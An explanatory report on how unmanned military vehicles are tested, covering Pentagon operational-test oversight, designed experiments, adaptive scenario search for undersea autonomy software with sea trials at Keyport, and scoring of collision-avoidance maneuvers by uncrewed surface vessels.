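# What Designed Experiments and Scenario Search Have Found in Tests of Unmanned Military Systems

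## How unmanned systems are tested and what counts as enough evidence

Unmanned military systems are aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and undersea craft that carry no crew. Some follow an operator's commands over a radio link. Others steer themselves, or run software that detects and classifies mines or vehicles in sonar, radar or camera data, which is called automatic target recognition. Before a military service buys such a system in quantity, it needs to know how well the system works, but no test budget can cover every combination of conditions. A mine-hunting vehicle, for example, may have to work over sand, mud or rock, in calm or rough seas, and against many kinds of mine, in any combination.

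Testers have two methods for choosing what to try. In a designed experiment, they vary selected conditions in a planned pattern to estimate the effect of each condition and of their combinations. In scenario search, an algorithm uses earlier results to pick the next simulated scenario, with the aim of finding failures or changes in behavior. Much of the public evidence on American systems, though, comes from reviews by the Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress set up the office in 1983, according to a history by the National Academies. The office judges whether a test covered enough, but its reviews often leave unclear whether the test was based on a formal designed experiment.

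### From developmental test to initial operational test

A system's first tests, called developmental tests, take place while engineers are still changing it. They look for faults and check specifications, such as whether the sonar reaches its stated range or the vehicle returns on command. The manufacturer runs some of them and government developmental testers run others, under the program manager, who is responsible for cost, schedule and performance. The manager works from a master test plan. DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Pentagon's acquisition school, explains that the plan sets out objectives, measures and resources for both developmental and operational tests, and that programs under Pentagon oversight need Pentagon approval for it.

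Operational tests assess whether typical military users can carry out realistic missions with the system. The program manager does not control these tests. Under the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), each military department's operational test agency, which reports to the service chief, plans and runs the test and writes its own evaluation. For programs on the Pentagon's oversight list, the test office approves the plan beforehand and separately analyzes the data afterwards. If the testers lose or fail to collect required data, the test remains incomplete unless the test office waives the requirement.

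An operational assessment is the early form of operational test. It may use pre-production equipment, and it gives a preliminary view of performance and risk. DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2016 said the office had begun to require an assessment of every program before the decision to start production, because flaws cost less to fix before then. The main test, called the initial operational test, comes later and covers the mission from end to end. It uses equipment built the way the production models will be, trained military operators and realistic combat conditions. For programs on the standard purchasing route, an operational assessment cannot replace the initial operational test.

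Testers judge whether a system is operationally effective and whether it is operationally suitable. It is effective if a unit equipped with it can accomplish its mission in realistic conditions. It is suitable if the unit can keep it in service, which depends on reliability, availability, maintenance and training, among other things. A vehicle that finds every mine but breaks down every few hours might be effective without being suitable, although bad enough reliability makes a system ineffective too.

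Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapon program may not move beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches, until it has completed its initial operational test. The test office must first approve the test plan in writing, including its funding. The manufacturer's employees may take part only in work they would also do when the system deploys in combat. An assessment based entirely on computer models, simulation or program documents does not count as this test. The program being tested pays for the test, which gives program offices a standing reason to want fewer runs.

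Faster purchasing routes follow this sequence less strictly. A program on the middle tier of acquisition, a route for rapid prototyping and fielding, holds an operational demonstration. If the system will go straight into service afterwards, the Department of Defense requires testers to plan the demonstration as though it were an initial operational test. But the test office approves and reviews only programs on the oversight list, which held 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programs in February 2026, according to Scanlon (2026) in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

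### Designed experiments and scenario search

A designed experiment starts with factors, the conditions that testers vary or record, such as seabed type, target type or sea state. Each factor has two or more settings, called levels. The response is what the testers measure on each run, such as whether the vehicle detected a mine or how far from the mine it was at detection. The design is the list of combinations of levels to run and how many times to run each.

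An invented example shows why combinations matter. Suppose a vehicle hunts for large metal mines and small plastic mines on two seabeds, smooth sand and cluttered rock, and its true probabilities of detection are as follows.

| Invented example | Large metal mine | Small plastic mine |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth sand | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Cluttered rock | 0.80 | 0.40 |

A tester who changes one factor at a time tries the metal mine on sand, the metal mine on rock, and the plastic mine on sand. Detection is 0.90 for the metal mine on sand, 0.10 lower on rock, and 0.05 lower with the plastic mine. The tester would expect 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.75 for the plastic mine on rock. The true figure is 0.40, because rock lowers detection by 0.10 for the metal mine but by 0.45 for the plastic one. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The tester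 missed this one by not testing the plastic mine on rock.

Running all four combinations does not solve the problem if the analyst then pools the results. The average of the four is about 0.74, which would meet a requirement of 0.70 even though the vehicle missed six in ten of the plastic mines on rock. A model with one overall effect for seabed and one for mine type, but no interaction term, is also inaccurate. It gives 0.49 for the worst case and 0.99 for the best, each about 0.09 too high.

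DOT&E's *Director, Operational Test and Evaluation FY 2014 Annual Report* (2015) describes the operational test of the Multi-spectral Targeting System, which Navy helicopter crews use to aim Hellfire missiles at fast small boats. The test covered a variety of threats, operating profiles, and sea and daylight conditions. The average over all the runs suggested that the system met its requirements, but a fuller statistical analysis of the same runs showed that it failed them significantly in some conditions. The test office believed that nobody would have noticed these failures if it had not pressed for the fuller analysis.

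Testers cannot observe the probabilities in the table directly, so they estimate them from counts of detections. Ten runs against plastic mines on rock might give four detections, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.74. (A method for computing such intervals captures the true value in at least 95 of 100 repeated tests.) Nine detections in ten runs against the metal mine on sand give an interval from about 0.55 to nearly 1. The two intervals overlap, so with ten runs each, even a drop from 0.90 to 0.40 is at the edge of what chance could produce. With a hundred runs each and the same proportions, the intervals narrow to 0.30–0.50 and 0.82–0.95 and no longer overlap, which makes chance a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

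Before a test, testers can calculate how likely a given number of runs is to reveal an effect of a given size. They call this probability the power of the test, and DOT&E considers it when reviewing a test plan. DOT&E's *FY 2013 Annual Report* warns that a test with low power may miss real flaws. DOT&E also used the calculation when the Navy asked to save money by cutting the free-flight shots in an assessment of its Long Range Anti-Ship Missile from 12 to 6, which would have dropped some target ranges and approach angles. DOT&E found that 12 was already the minimum and refused, and the Navy accepted the decision.

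Testers can gain precision without adding runs. One way is to record a distance or a time instead of a hit or a miss, because a pass/fail score discards most of the information from a run. DOT&E estimated that this cuts the test size by half or more. Another way is to run only some of the combinations of factor levels. Seven factors with two levels each make 128 combinations before any repeats. A well-chosen fraction of these still shows the effect of each factor, but some interactions cannot be told apart.

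Dropping a factor altogether is a worse choice, and the 2013 guidance calls it a false economy. If the invented vehicle were tested without the plastic mine, the results would be 0.90 and 0.80 and testers would see no problem. The same guidance rejects uncontrolled "free play", in which the two sides fight and testers take whatever conditions come up. Under the guidance, testers set the conditions deliberately, then let operators and the mock enemy react as they would in combat. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still supports designed experiments as the way to get the most from scarce test resources.

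In scenario search, the tester supplies a simulator, a range for each condition and a score for the outcome. Instead of following a fixed pattern, an algorithm runs a first batch of scenarios and uses the scores to choose the next ones, concentrating on places where a failure or an abrupt change seems likely. Researchers have used this kind of search with undersea vehicles to map performance boundaries, the regions where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the outcome. For the invented mine hunter, a search would soon concentrate on plastic mines over rock, and might find the amount of clutter at which detection collapses. A designed experiment would spread its runs over all four combinations and produce an estimate for each, which makes it better than search for estimating performance across the conditions but worse for finding where behavior changes. Search also cannot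 find a failure that its simulator cannot produce.

Neither method alone gives the failure rate in service, because neither samples conditions in the proportions the fleet will meet. Using the four invented probabilities from earlier, if 85 percent of the mines in a theater are metal ones on sand and the rest divide equally among the other three cases, the vehicle will detect about 87 percent of all the mines. If half are plastic ones on rock, a fifth fall in each of the two middle cases and a tenth are metal ones on sand, the same vehicle will detect 62 percent. Getting a service rate from test results therefore requires knowing the mix of conditions, and in war the enemy chooses a good part of that mix. Counting failures from a search would mislead even more, because the algorithm is designed to find them.

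### Bad performance, inadequate tests and too few data

After an initial operational test, the law requires the test office to give its opinion on whether the test was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. Readers of test reports often confuse these two opinions with each other, and both with a shortage of data.

Whether a test is adequate depends on the conclusion it has to support, and even a finding of poor performance needs an adequate test. The Army's Integrated Air and Missile Defense system, which links radars and launchers, went into a user test against the test office's advice. It was so immature that testers could evaluate less than a third of the effectiveness measures. DOT&E still judged the test adequate to confirm that effectiveness, suitability and survivability were all poor, though the same runs could not have shown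 that the system was good.

A finding that a test was inadequate is not, by itself, evidence about the quality of the system. The causes DOT&E listed for fiscal 2025 include test articles that differed from the fielded system, weak models, unrealistic range conditions, and early fielding with no operational test. A test can also be inadequate despite sophisticated statistics. In a case from the fiscal 2014 report, statisticians at a Pentagon center of expertise designed a self-defense test for a new destroyer and its radar, but their instructions restricted them to a limited set of conditions. The design was sound for those conditions but left out the zone close to the ship, where missiles, radars and control systems interact in ways nobody yet understood. DOT&E called that zone "the most crucial region of the battlespace".

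In fiscal 2025, the test office had too few data to reach a full judgment on effectiveness, suitability or survivability in ten of its 28 system evaluations, so it commented on progress instead. This finding overlaps with a finding of inadequate testing, because a shortage of data is one of the listed reasons for calling a test inadequate. But a short operational assessment can be completed as planned and still produce too few data for a full judgment.

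The shortage shows up most often in tests of reliability. The usual measure is the mean time between operational mission failures, which is operating hours divided by the number of faults that stopped the system from carrying out its mission. Suppose, in a second invented case, that a vehicle must average 100 hours between failures, the test lasts 60 hours, and failures occur at a constant rate. Finishing the test without a failure would be weak evidence that the vehicle meets the requirement, because one that averages only 50 hours would do the same about three times in ten. Four failures would be strong evidence that it falls short, because a vehicle that met the requirement would have four or more in only about one in 300 such tests. A short test can therefore show that a system fails its requirement far more easily than it can show that the system meets it. DOT&E found in 2016 that, over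 three years, 13 percent of reliability requirements had a planned test shorter than the required figure itself.

### The public record

Outsiders learn about this testing mainly from the test office's annual reports, which are summaries. The fiscal 2025 volume has three pages each on the MQ-25 Stingray, a carrier-based unmanned aircraft, and the MQ-4C Triton, an unmanned patrol aircraft. The full evaluations behind such entries are often classified. The public entries usually include a prose description of the test and a judgment of its coverage, but seldom the table of factors, levels and run counts that a reader would need to check that judgment. The testers may still have had a design, but without the table, readers have to take the office's word that a test was "adequate".

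The office that gives this assessment has also shrunk. Scanlon reported that its authorized civilian positions fell from 126 to 30. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the reorganization the Secretary of Defense ordered in May 2025 streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programs.

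On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said the removal was meant to strengthen operational security. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group, argued that it appears to break federal law, which requires an unclassified annual report and public access to reports that the Pentagon must send to Congress. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) quotes a letter to the Secretary of Defense in which Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected to the removal. As of August 17, anyone who had the addresses could still open the files on the Pentagon's site, and POGO has since posted its own copies.

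## Computer search for failure scenarios in undersea vehicle autonomy

An undersea vehicle spends most of a mission out of radio contact, so its software must decide whether to go around an obstacle, skip a waypoint or head home before the battery runs out. Test ranges can conduct only a few live runs of such software. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory therefore built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), which runs the software through many thousands of simulated missions and picks out the few that seem most worth repeating in the water. The Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center paid for the work. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018), the doctoral dissertation of the tool's lead algorithm developer, gives the fullest account. The published work on RAPT describes scenario search benchmarked against evenly spread samples,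 but no formal designed experiment.

### From finding faults to finding boundaries

In the early 1990s Alan Schultz, John Grefenstette and Kenneth De Jong, with the Naval Research Laboratory, used a genetic algorithm to test vehicle controllers. A genetic algorithm scores a population of candidate scenarios in a simulator, then recombines and mutates the best to produce the next generation. Each scenario was a combination of faults in the simulated vehicle. The researchers looked for minor faults that made the mission fail and severe faults that the controller could handle.

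A genetic algorithm needs a formula for scoring scenarios. Later researchers who searched for failures in autonomous vehicles mostly used a formula that rewards getting close to a collision. Mullins objects that the formula is hard to write and has to be rewritten for each vehicle and mission, and that an optimizer tends to refine one extreme case while leaving the rest of the test space unexplored.

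RAPT searches for performance boundaries instead. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) gives an example in which a vehicle tries to reach a waypoint through a narrow channel. The vehicle collides when one obstacle is at 0.80 on the map's horizontal scale. When the obstacle is at 0.79, the vehicle avoids the collision, estimates that the long way around would take too much fuel, and heads for the recovery point. An engineer can compare two such scenarios, almost identical but with different outcomes, to see what the software's decision depends on. Testing far from any boundary, where the vehicle nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, reveals much less about how the software decides.

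### One cycle of the search

The engineer first sets the ranges of the conditions (the state space) and the scores (the score space). For an undersea mission, the conditions might include the start time, which determines the tide, and the scores might include the fuel used. RAPT treats the vehicle's software as a black box, so every score has to come from behavior visible from outside.

A computing cluster runs a first batch of randomly chosen scenarios, and RAPT fits a surrogate model to the scores. A surrogate is a cheap statistical stand-in for the simulator, which predicts the score of a scenario that nobody has run yet. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, used Gaussian process regression for this. For any scenario X it gives a predicted score μ(X) and an uncertainty σ(X), which grows with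 distance from the scenarios already run. RAPT then draws a large set of candidate scenarios and computes for each one

information(X) = |∇μ(X)|^g × σ(X)^v

where ∇μ is the slope of the predicted score and the engineer tunes the exponents g and v. The candidates with the highest values become the next batch, and the cycle repeats until the budget of runs is spent.

Multiplying the two terms keeps the search from concentrating runs in one place. Near a boundary that RAPT has already sampled densely, the slope is steep but the uncertainty is close to zero, so the product is small. The product is also small where the surrogate predicts a flat surface, even if RAPT has made few runs there, so later batches could also miss a boundary that the early batches missed. Spreading some runs evenly at the start reduces that risk. For its sea trial, the team allotted 30,000 of 150,000 simulated scenarios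 to this general search.

Fitting a Gaussian process also becomes very slow as runs accumulate, because the computing time grows with the cube of their number. The team's later version drops the fitted surface and ranks each candidate using its nearest neighbors among the completed runs, multiplying the variance of their scores by their average distance from the candidate. A candidate ranks high if its neighbors had mixed outcomes and lie far away.

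After the runs, RAPT sorts them by kind of outcome, called a performance mode, such as completing the mission but breaking a safety rule. Pass/fail scores define the modes directly. For continuous scores, RAPT uses mean-shift clustering, which groups similar scores without needing the number of groups in advance. A second clustering algorithm splits each mode into separate regions of the state space. RAPT then matches each scenario with its nearest neighbor in a different mode and returns the pairs that lie within a set distance, closest first.

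### Tests on functions with known boundaries

Nobody knows in advance where a real vehicle's boundaries are, so the team started with three mathematical functions that had known boundaries built in. Custom2d has two inputs, a continuous output and 11 artificial features, including peaks, plateaus and cliffs. Plates2d also has two inputs, but its output is a label that changes abruptly from one region to the next. Plates3d is the same kind of function with three inputs.

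In the 2017 article, Mullins and colleagues compared the Gaussian-process search with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each input into equal slices and puts one sample in each slice, so the samples spread out regardless of the results. The Gaussian-process search did better on every measure. On Plates2d, it covered nearly the whole boundary with fewer than half as many samples. The article shows this comparison in scatter plots, without a table.

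A year later, Mullins reported how many samples each method needed to cover 90 percent of the known boundaries. The benchmark was a different even-spread method, the Sobol sequence.

| Test function | Even spread (Sobol) | Gaussian-process search | Nearest-neighbor search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom2d | 800 | 700 | 700 |
| Plates2d | 1,100 | 600 | 500 |
| Plates3d | 26,200 | 21,300 | 12,100 |

The nearest-neighbor search needed about half as many samples as the even spread where the boundaries were sharp, and saved only an eighth on Custom2d, which has gentler slopes. Going from two inputs to three raised its requirement 24-fold, and raised that of the even spread by about as much. So the search made each problem cheaper without changing how fast the cost grows with the number of inputs. (The same table also gives precision and coverage after a fixed number of samples, but several of those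 figures are identical for the two two-input functions, probably through a copying error.)

The table in the 2017 article covers a different step, identifying the boundaries once the runs are done. To test this step separately from the search, the team used Latin hypercube samples, 5,000 for each two-input function and 15,000 for Plates3d. It compared mean-shift clustering with a simpler filter that keeps the 10% of samples where the score changes most steeply. Precision is the share of flagged samples that were near a boundary, and recall is the share of samples near a boundary that the method flagged.

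| Test function | Steepest-slope filter: precision / recall | Mean shift: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Custom2d | 75.6% / 57.6% | 50.2% / 86.1% |
| Plates2d | 96.6% / 33.4% | 100% / 87.7% |
| Plates3d | 83.8% / 89.2% | 100% / 60.5% |

Mullins and colleagues conclude that mean shift has better precision and recall when outcomes are discrete. Their figures support this for Plates2d, but on Plates3d mean shift missed about 40 percent of the samples near a boundary, while the filter missed 11 percent. Every sample that mean shift flagged on the two discrete functions was near a boundary, but an engineer could not assume that it had found every boundary.

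### Simulated undersea missions

The 2017 article also describes a simple undersea mission. A vehicle has to cross a 2-kilometer area to a goal and then reach a recovery point before its battery runs out. Three square obstacles, each 400 meters on a side, can move east–west and north–south, which gives six inputs. Each run is scored on whether the vehicle reached the goal and whether it reached the recovery point. The planner estimates the distance left in the mission and turns for the recovery point if the battery will not last. The team deliberately made the planner naive so there would be boundaries to find. The article gives no numerical results for this mission.

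The team's 2018 paper in the *Journal of Systems and Software*, also a chapter of Mullins's dissertation, reports numerical results for an undersea mission. Test engineers at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center's Keyport division, in Washington State, helped design the mission. The vehicle had to survey three areas in a given order, surface in a transmission area during a time window, and return to a recovery point, while avoiding obstacles and a no-go area. Eighteen inputs varied, including the start time, the transmission window and the positions of five obstacles. The tidal current peaked at 3 meters per second, the vehicle's top speed. The team again used a deliberately poor planner so that all four combinations of mission success or failure and safety success or failure would occur often enough.

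Because there were so many inputs, the team added a step that estimates how strongly each one affects the scores and scales down those that hardly matter, so the search can ignore them. In a trial on Plates3d with up to ten irrelevant inputs added, the plain nearest-neighbor search lost about 90 percent of its precision, while the version with scaling lost about 15 percent.

The team submitted a million runs each for the scaled search and an even Sobol spread, in batches of 10,000. After it discarded invalid scenarios, such as those with an obstacle on top of the recovery point, 883,000 search runs and 850,000 Sobol runs remained. The search sampled the rare outcomes more often than the Sobol spread did. The most common boundary, between total failure and a safe return without completing the mission, had a 20 percent smaller share of the search's sample, and the shares of the other boundaries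 were at least 50 percent larger. The search's runs were also about 10 percent closer, on average, to the nearest boundary.

That is a modest gain for a million runs. Mullins argues that the gain matters because distances in 18 dimensions are deceptive: a gap of 0.01 in the tool's normalized units can amount to 27 minutes of start time or 457 meters in the position of a small obstacle. The same figures show how far apart the two scenarios in a pair can be. The tool's cutoff for a pair in this study was a percentile of the distances it had found, so it would return some pairs however far apart they were. Nobody knew the true boundaries of this mission, so the team could not say what share of them the search had found.

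Some of the pairs were still informative. In one pair, the vehicle followed the same path in both scenarios until it reached a barrier, which it got around in only one of them. Its navigation method treated goals as attracting the vehicle and obstacles as repelling it, which can trap it where the two effects cancel out. Engineers already knew of this weakness, but the pair shows an arrangement of obstacles that triggers it.

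In another, less obvious pair, the scenarios differed slightly in the transmission window, and the vehicle completed its mission in the one with the shorter window. The earlier deadline made it stop trying to get past the barriers and leave to transmit, which left enough fuel for the surveys. On the way home it became stuck between the barriers and the no-go area, until its low-fuel rule sent it straight through the no-go area. With the longer window it failed the mission but broke no safety rule. An engineer who tested the transmission rule and the fuel rule separately would probably not have predicted this.

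### Navigation error and misleading scores

In these simulations, the same scenario always gave the same result, but at sea results would vary because currents fluctuate and a submerged vehicle's estimate of its own position drifts. For the 2019 article, Mullins and colleagues added both effects to the simulator. They generated 40,000 scenarios with five inputs (the start time and the coordinates of one obstacle and one no-go area) and ran each scenario ten times. The vehicle had to explore two small survey areas and return. Its sonar could detect the obstacle, but the vehicle could avoid the no-go area only by knowing its own position.

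The planner did not account for error in the position estimate, and even small errors caused failures. The vehicle cut through the no-go area or missed a survey area while its software estimated that it was on course. In three runs of the same scenario, the vehicle once succeeded completely, once returned safely without completing the mission, and once completed the mission with a safety violation.

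Pass/fail scores are misleading when the planned route skirts a no-go area, because a drift of a few meters decides whether a run passes. If a run passes with probability p, the variance of the score is p(1 − p), which is greatest, at 0.25, when half the runs pass. The variance near the no-go area is therefore high, and the tool reports a boundary even though the vehicle follows nearly the same path every time and its software makes the same decisions.

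The opposite error also occurs. Mullins describes a scenario, started near the peak of the tide, in which slightly different position estimates led the software to different conclusions about whether the vehicle had enough fuel to continue. The vehicle got home safely in about half the runs and hit an obstacle on the way back in the rest. The team was looking for this kind of change in decision, but the variance of the pass/fail mission score was lower there than where only navigation error affected the outcome. The scenario showed up instead in a continuous score, the closest distance to the survey area, whose variance spiked because the vehicle sometimes turned back early.

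The team therefore arranged its scores in a tree, with mission and safety success at the top and measurements such as distance to a waypoint at the bottom. The tool clusters the runs by the top scores, then splits each cluster using the scores one level down, continuing down the tree. This took about 20 seconds for a tree with 66 measurements at the bottom, compared with about two hours for the old method, which clustered on all 66 at once.

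Mullins and colleagues tested whether the new boundaries held up under noise by training a classifier to tell the two sides of each boundary apart while they raised the drift in the position estimate from zero to 1 meter per second. With pass/fail boundaries, the classifier got steadily worse as the drift increased, until it did no better than guessing. With boundaries based on distance to the waypoint and to the recovery point, its error stayed constant. These boundaries did not move even when the drift made the vehicle consistently miss its targets. They are therefore a good guide to what the software decides but not to whether the mission succeeds, so a tester needs both kinds of score.

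Even with continuous scores, an engineer has to choose a few measurements to search on, because searching on all of them at once spreads the runs too thinly. If the first search used only the top-level scores, it will locate the boundaries lower in the tree imprecisely, and Mullins recommends a second round of simulations around the ones that look interesting.

Noise also makes the search less effective. The team blurred the boundaries of a two-input test function, so that outcomes near a boundary depended on chance, and then widened the blur. The nearest-neighbor search at first kept its advantage over even sampling, then gradually lost it. Once the standard deviation of the blur reached 0.35, the search placed its samples no differently from the Sobol sequence. By then the outcomes overlapped across the whole space, and no region was more likely than another to reveal a boundary. The experiment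 does not establish how wide the blur would be for a real vehicle.

According to Mullins, failures that can occur anywhere harm the search more. When an intermittent fault ruins one run among many similar runs that succeeded, the search treats the failure as a boundary and adds more runs there. The search's performance dropped steeply as the rate of such random outcomes rose from zero to 10 percent, but it still did better than spreading runs evenly.

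### Boundary pairs in the water at Keyport

From November 14 to 17, 2017, the team tested its simulated boundaries at the Keyport range. The vehicle was an Iver2, a torpedo-shaped craft about 5 feet long and weighing about 60 pounds. It ran the laboratory's own autonomy software as a stand-in for a Navy system. The Iver2 had no sonar that could detect obstacles, and the team had no practical way to put large obstacles in the water, so the team defined no-go areas in software and fed the vehicle simulated sonar detections of them. The trial could therefore test the software's decisions and the vehicle's movement, but not its sensing.

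The mission was a smaller version of the earlier one, with 13 inputs and runs of less than 30 minutes. Of the 150,000 scenarios the team generated, 123,000 produced usable results. The vehicle completed its mission in 93 percent of them and broke a safety rule in 57 percent. The range schedule allowed 24 runs in the water, so the team chose five boundary pairs, or ten scenarios, and planned to run each scenario twice and keep the other four runs in reserve.

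Before going to sea, the team simulated 2,000 slight variations of each chosen scenario. Most of the scenarios were much closer to a boundary than the main search had indicated. For the third pair, the estimated distance dropped from about 0.25 to 0.05 or less. Several were also close to boundaries that the main search had not found. Even 123,000 runs had left large gaps in a 13-dimensional space. The team prepared modified versions of the third and fourth pairs, with the two scenarios in each pair moved further apart.

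In the water, the team soon found that its simulator's tide data had almost no relation to the actual currents. The vehicle also moved at a different speed than in simulation, though Mullins's account is inconsistent about whether it was faster or slower. Either way, the mismatch shifted all the results together, so repeating a run would not have averaged it out.

| Pair | What the boundary separates | Result in the water |
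|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entering or avoiding a no-go area near the first waypoint | Matched the simulation |
| 2 | Abandoning or attempting a waypoint near a no-go area | Predicted decision occurred, but the rest of the route differed |
| 3 | Finishing the surveys or leaving early to transmit | Both scenarios fell on the same side until the team adjusted them |
| 4 | Resuming the surveys after transmitting or going home | Both scenarios fell on the same side until the team adjusted them, and the vehicle then went home earlier than predicted |
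| 5 | Succeeding or running short of fuel after transmitting first | Matched the simulation, but weather limited the team to one run of the pair |

Mullins says this confirmed the boundaries and was the first time anyone had run search-generated tests of an autonomous vehicle in the field. The evidence for the first pair is good, but the fifth pair had only one run of each scenario. For the third and fourth pairs, the team changed the transmission window or the starting battery level by hand until the two scenarios gave different results. This shows that the vehicle does switch behavior somewhere near those conditions, but also that the simulator had put the switch in the wrong place. The dissertation presents the results as overlaid tracks, without a count of runs and outcomes for each scenario, so readers cannot tell how repeatable each one was.

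A range could still use the tool, because in all five cases the simulator correctly predicted which decisions would be sensitive. It was less reliable in predicting the exact battery level or window length at which they would change. A test team would need spare runs to find the threshold in the water, though up-to-date measurements of the current would probably reduce the number. Mullins suggests software that estimates the error during a trial and corrects the remaining predictions.

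### Use at Keyport and later work

According to the 2017 article, one of its authors led the installation at Keyport. Mullins writes that the software is in place there and that the range will use it to design more tests of undersea vehicles. Neither the dissertation nor the 2019 article reports a test of a Navy vehicle's own software, such as the mine-hunting Knifefish's.

The dissertation also tries to speed up the search by imitating the software under test, because some autonomy software runs only in real time, which makes thousands of simulated missions impractical. Mullins trained a small neural network on 250 simulated missions to copy the decisions of one undersea planner. The network computed commands more than 100 times as fast as the planner and reproduced its outcome in about 84 percent of missions. It was weakest at predicting when the vehicle would abort the mission and return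 early. In a check on 5,000 scenarios, 87 percent of the network's boundary regions matched those of the real planner, and 95 percent of its wrong predictions lay close to a boundary. Engineers could therefore search with the copy, then run the slower real software near the boundaries the copy indicates. Mullins tested both parts of this plan only in simulation.

Stankiewicz (2022), in *Path Planning and Performance Evaluation Strategies for Marine Robotic Systems*, later applied a related search to a collision-avoidance planner for surface vessels, and also compared software versions to find conditions where an update had made performance worse. Cara LaPointe, co-director of the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy, described a similar use for RAPT in an interview with the trade magazine Uncrewed Systems Technology (2023). The institute had paid for a graphical interface that shows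 engineers where a software change has improved a vehicle's performance and where it has not.

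## Collision-avoidance and team trials of uncrewed surface vessels

An uncrewed surface vessel has to share the water with ships whose officers expect it to follow the same traffic rules they do, the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGS). When two motor vessels are at risk of colliding, the rules usually make one the give-way vessel, which must keep clear, and the other the stand-on vessel, which must hold its course and speed. An overtaking vessel gives way. In a crossing, the vessel with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side gives way. When two vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard. A stand-on vessel may act if the other fails to, but in a crossing it should avoid turning to port, because a late turn by the other ship could then cause a collision.

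The rules require a turn "large enough to be readily apparent" and a safe passing distance, but they give no number for either, so the mariner must judge. Mike Heistand, a systems engineer at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, said in a press release from the laboratory that some captains wanted a turn of 25 degrees as a rule of thumb and others wanted 30. Experts used to stand on the bridge during trials of uncrewed vessels and grade each maneuver by hand. They cannot do this for a test that varies encounter angle, speed and range over thousands of simulated runs, and two graders may mark the same run differently. Testers therefore need a formula that computes a score from the recorded tracks.

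### Scoring an encounter

Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues, in *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, proposed such scores as a step toward a "road test" for autonomous vessels. Their method checks a vessel's track against each rule that applies. The Applied Physics Laboratory's Performance Analysis Toolset instead combines general measurements into one number. Heistand and Payne (2025), in *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres*, set out the laboratory's scoring method for two vessels:

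score = (size of turn + size of speed change + number of turns + number of speed changes + course indecision + speed indecision + distance + time + 3 × closest range + 2 × bow crossing) / 13

Each term runs from 0 to 1. A first turn of 30 degrees earns full marks, as does a first speed change of 5 knots. Repeated small changes lose marks. The range term compares the closest approach with a minimum that the operator sets. A zero for time, range or bow crossing makes the whole score zero.

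Heistand and Payne illustrate the method with two simulated crossings in which the vessel had to give way and stay 2 nautical miles clear. In one, it swung back and forth, changed speed several times, passed at 1.89 miles and scored 0.74. In the other, it made one obvious turn, kept its speed, passed at 1.97 miles and scored 0.99. The software used basic if-then rules and idealized sensors, so these scores illustrate the method and are not ratings of any Navy vessel.

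The formula as printed does not quite produce these scores. A vessel that keeps its speed scores zero on the speed-change term, which caps its total at 12/13, or 0.92. The laboratory's software presumably handles that term differently when a turn alone is enough. The formula also penalizes near misses only lightly. An otherwise perfect vessel that passed at 1 percent of the minimum range would score 0.77, more than the indecisive vessel that stayed 1.89 miles away. Heistand and Payne set no passing score and offer the method for comparing versions of the same software, where this matters less than it would in a safety approval.

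The laboratory has introduced the toolset in several Navy programs, including the prototype vessels Sea Hunter and Sea Hawk, but neither the press release nor the article gives a score for either vessel. The article describes sea trials of head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters with ships that did and did not obey the rules. The testers chose calm days and kept other traffic away so that they could repeat the runs. The article omits the number of runs and their results, so it documents a structured test but not a formal designed experiment.

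The laboratory also wants to put the software through the same simulated scenarios as Navy officers in training, have instructors grade both without knowing which is which, and compare the toolset's scores with the instructors' grades. According to Johns Hopkins APL, early results showed some correlation but it was "too early to draw any conclusions", and engineers were reworking parts of the algorithm where the scores and grades disagreed. Heistand and Payne still list the comparison with human ship handlers as a next step.

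### Searching for bad encounters

Leidos, the contractor that built Sea Hunter, had former naval officers use a designed-experiment method to draw up more than 750 meeting, crossing and overtaking scenarios. The company reported running about 26,000 simulations and testing the collision-avoidance software on a smaller boat against one interfering vessel. It described the approach but did not list the factor levels or scores.

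Stankiewicz instead tested a collision-avoidance planner for a 29-foot inflatable boat by using scenario search to look for low-scoring encounters. In each simulation, the boat headed for a waypoint at 6 meters per second. The simplest set of encounters varied the other ship's relative heading, its relative speed (up to 16 meters per second) and its sideways offset (up to 200 meters either way). In this set, the other ship never changed course or speed. The next set also varied how near the waypoint the ships met and how much room the other ship tried to leave. The largest set had two other ships.

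The score was a weighted average, with a weight of 15 for safety, 3 for following the rules and 1 for reaching the waypoint efficiently. The safety score used a zone around each vessel that extended further ahead and to starboard, because crossing in front of a ship is riskier than passing behind it at the same distance. When the boat met one other ship, Stankiewicz scored how well it followed the rules with the method of Woerner and colleagues. That method does not work with two other ships, because the boat may have to hold its course for one and give way to the other.

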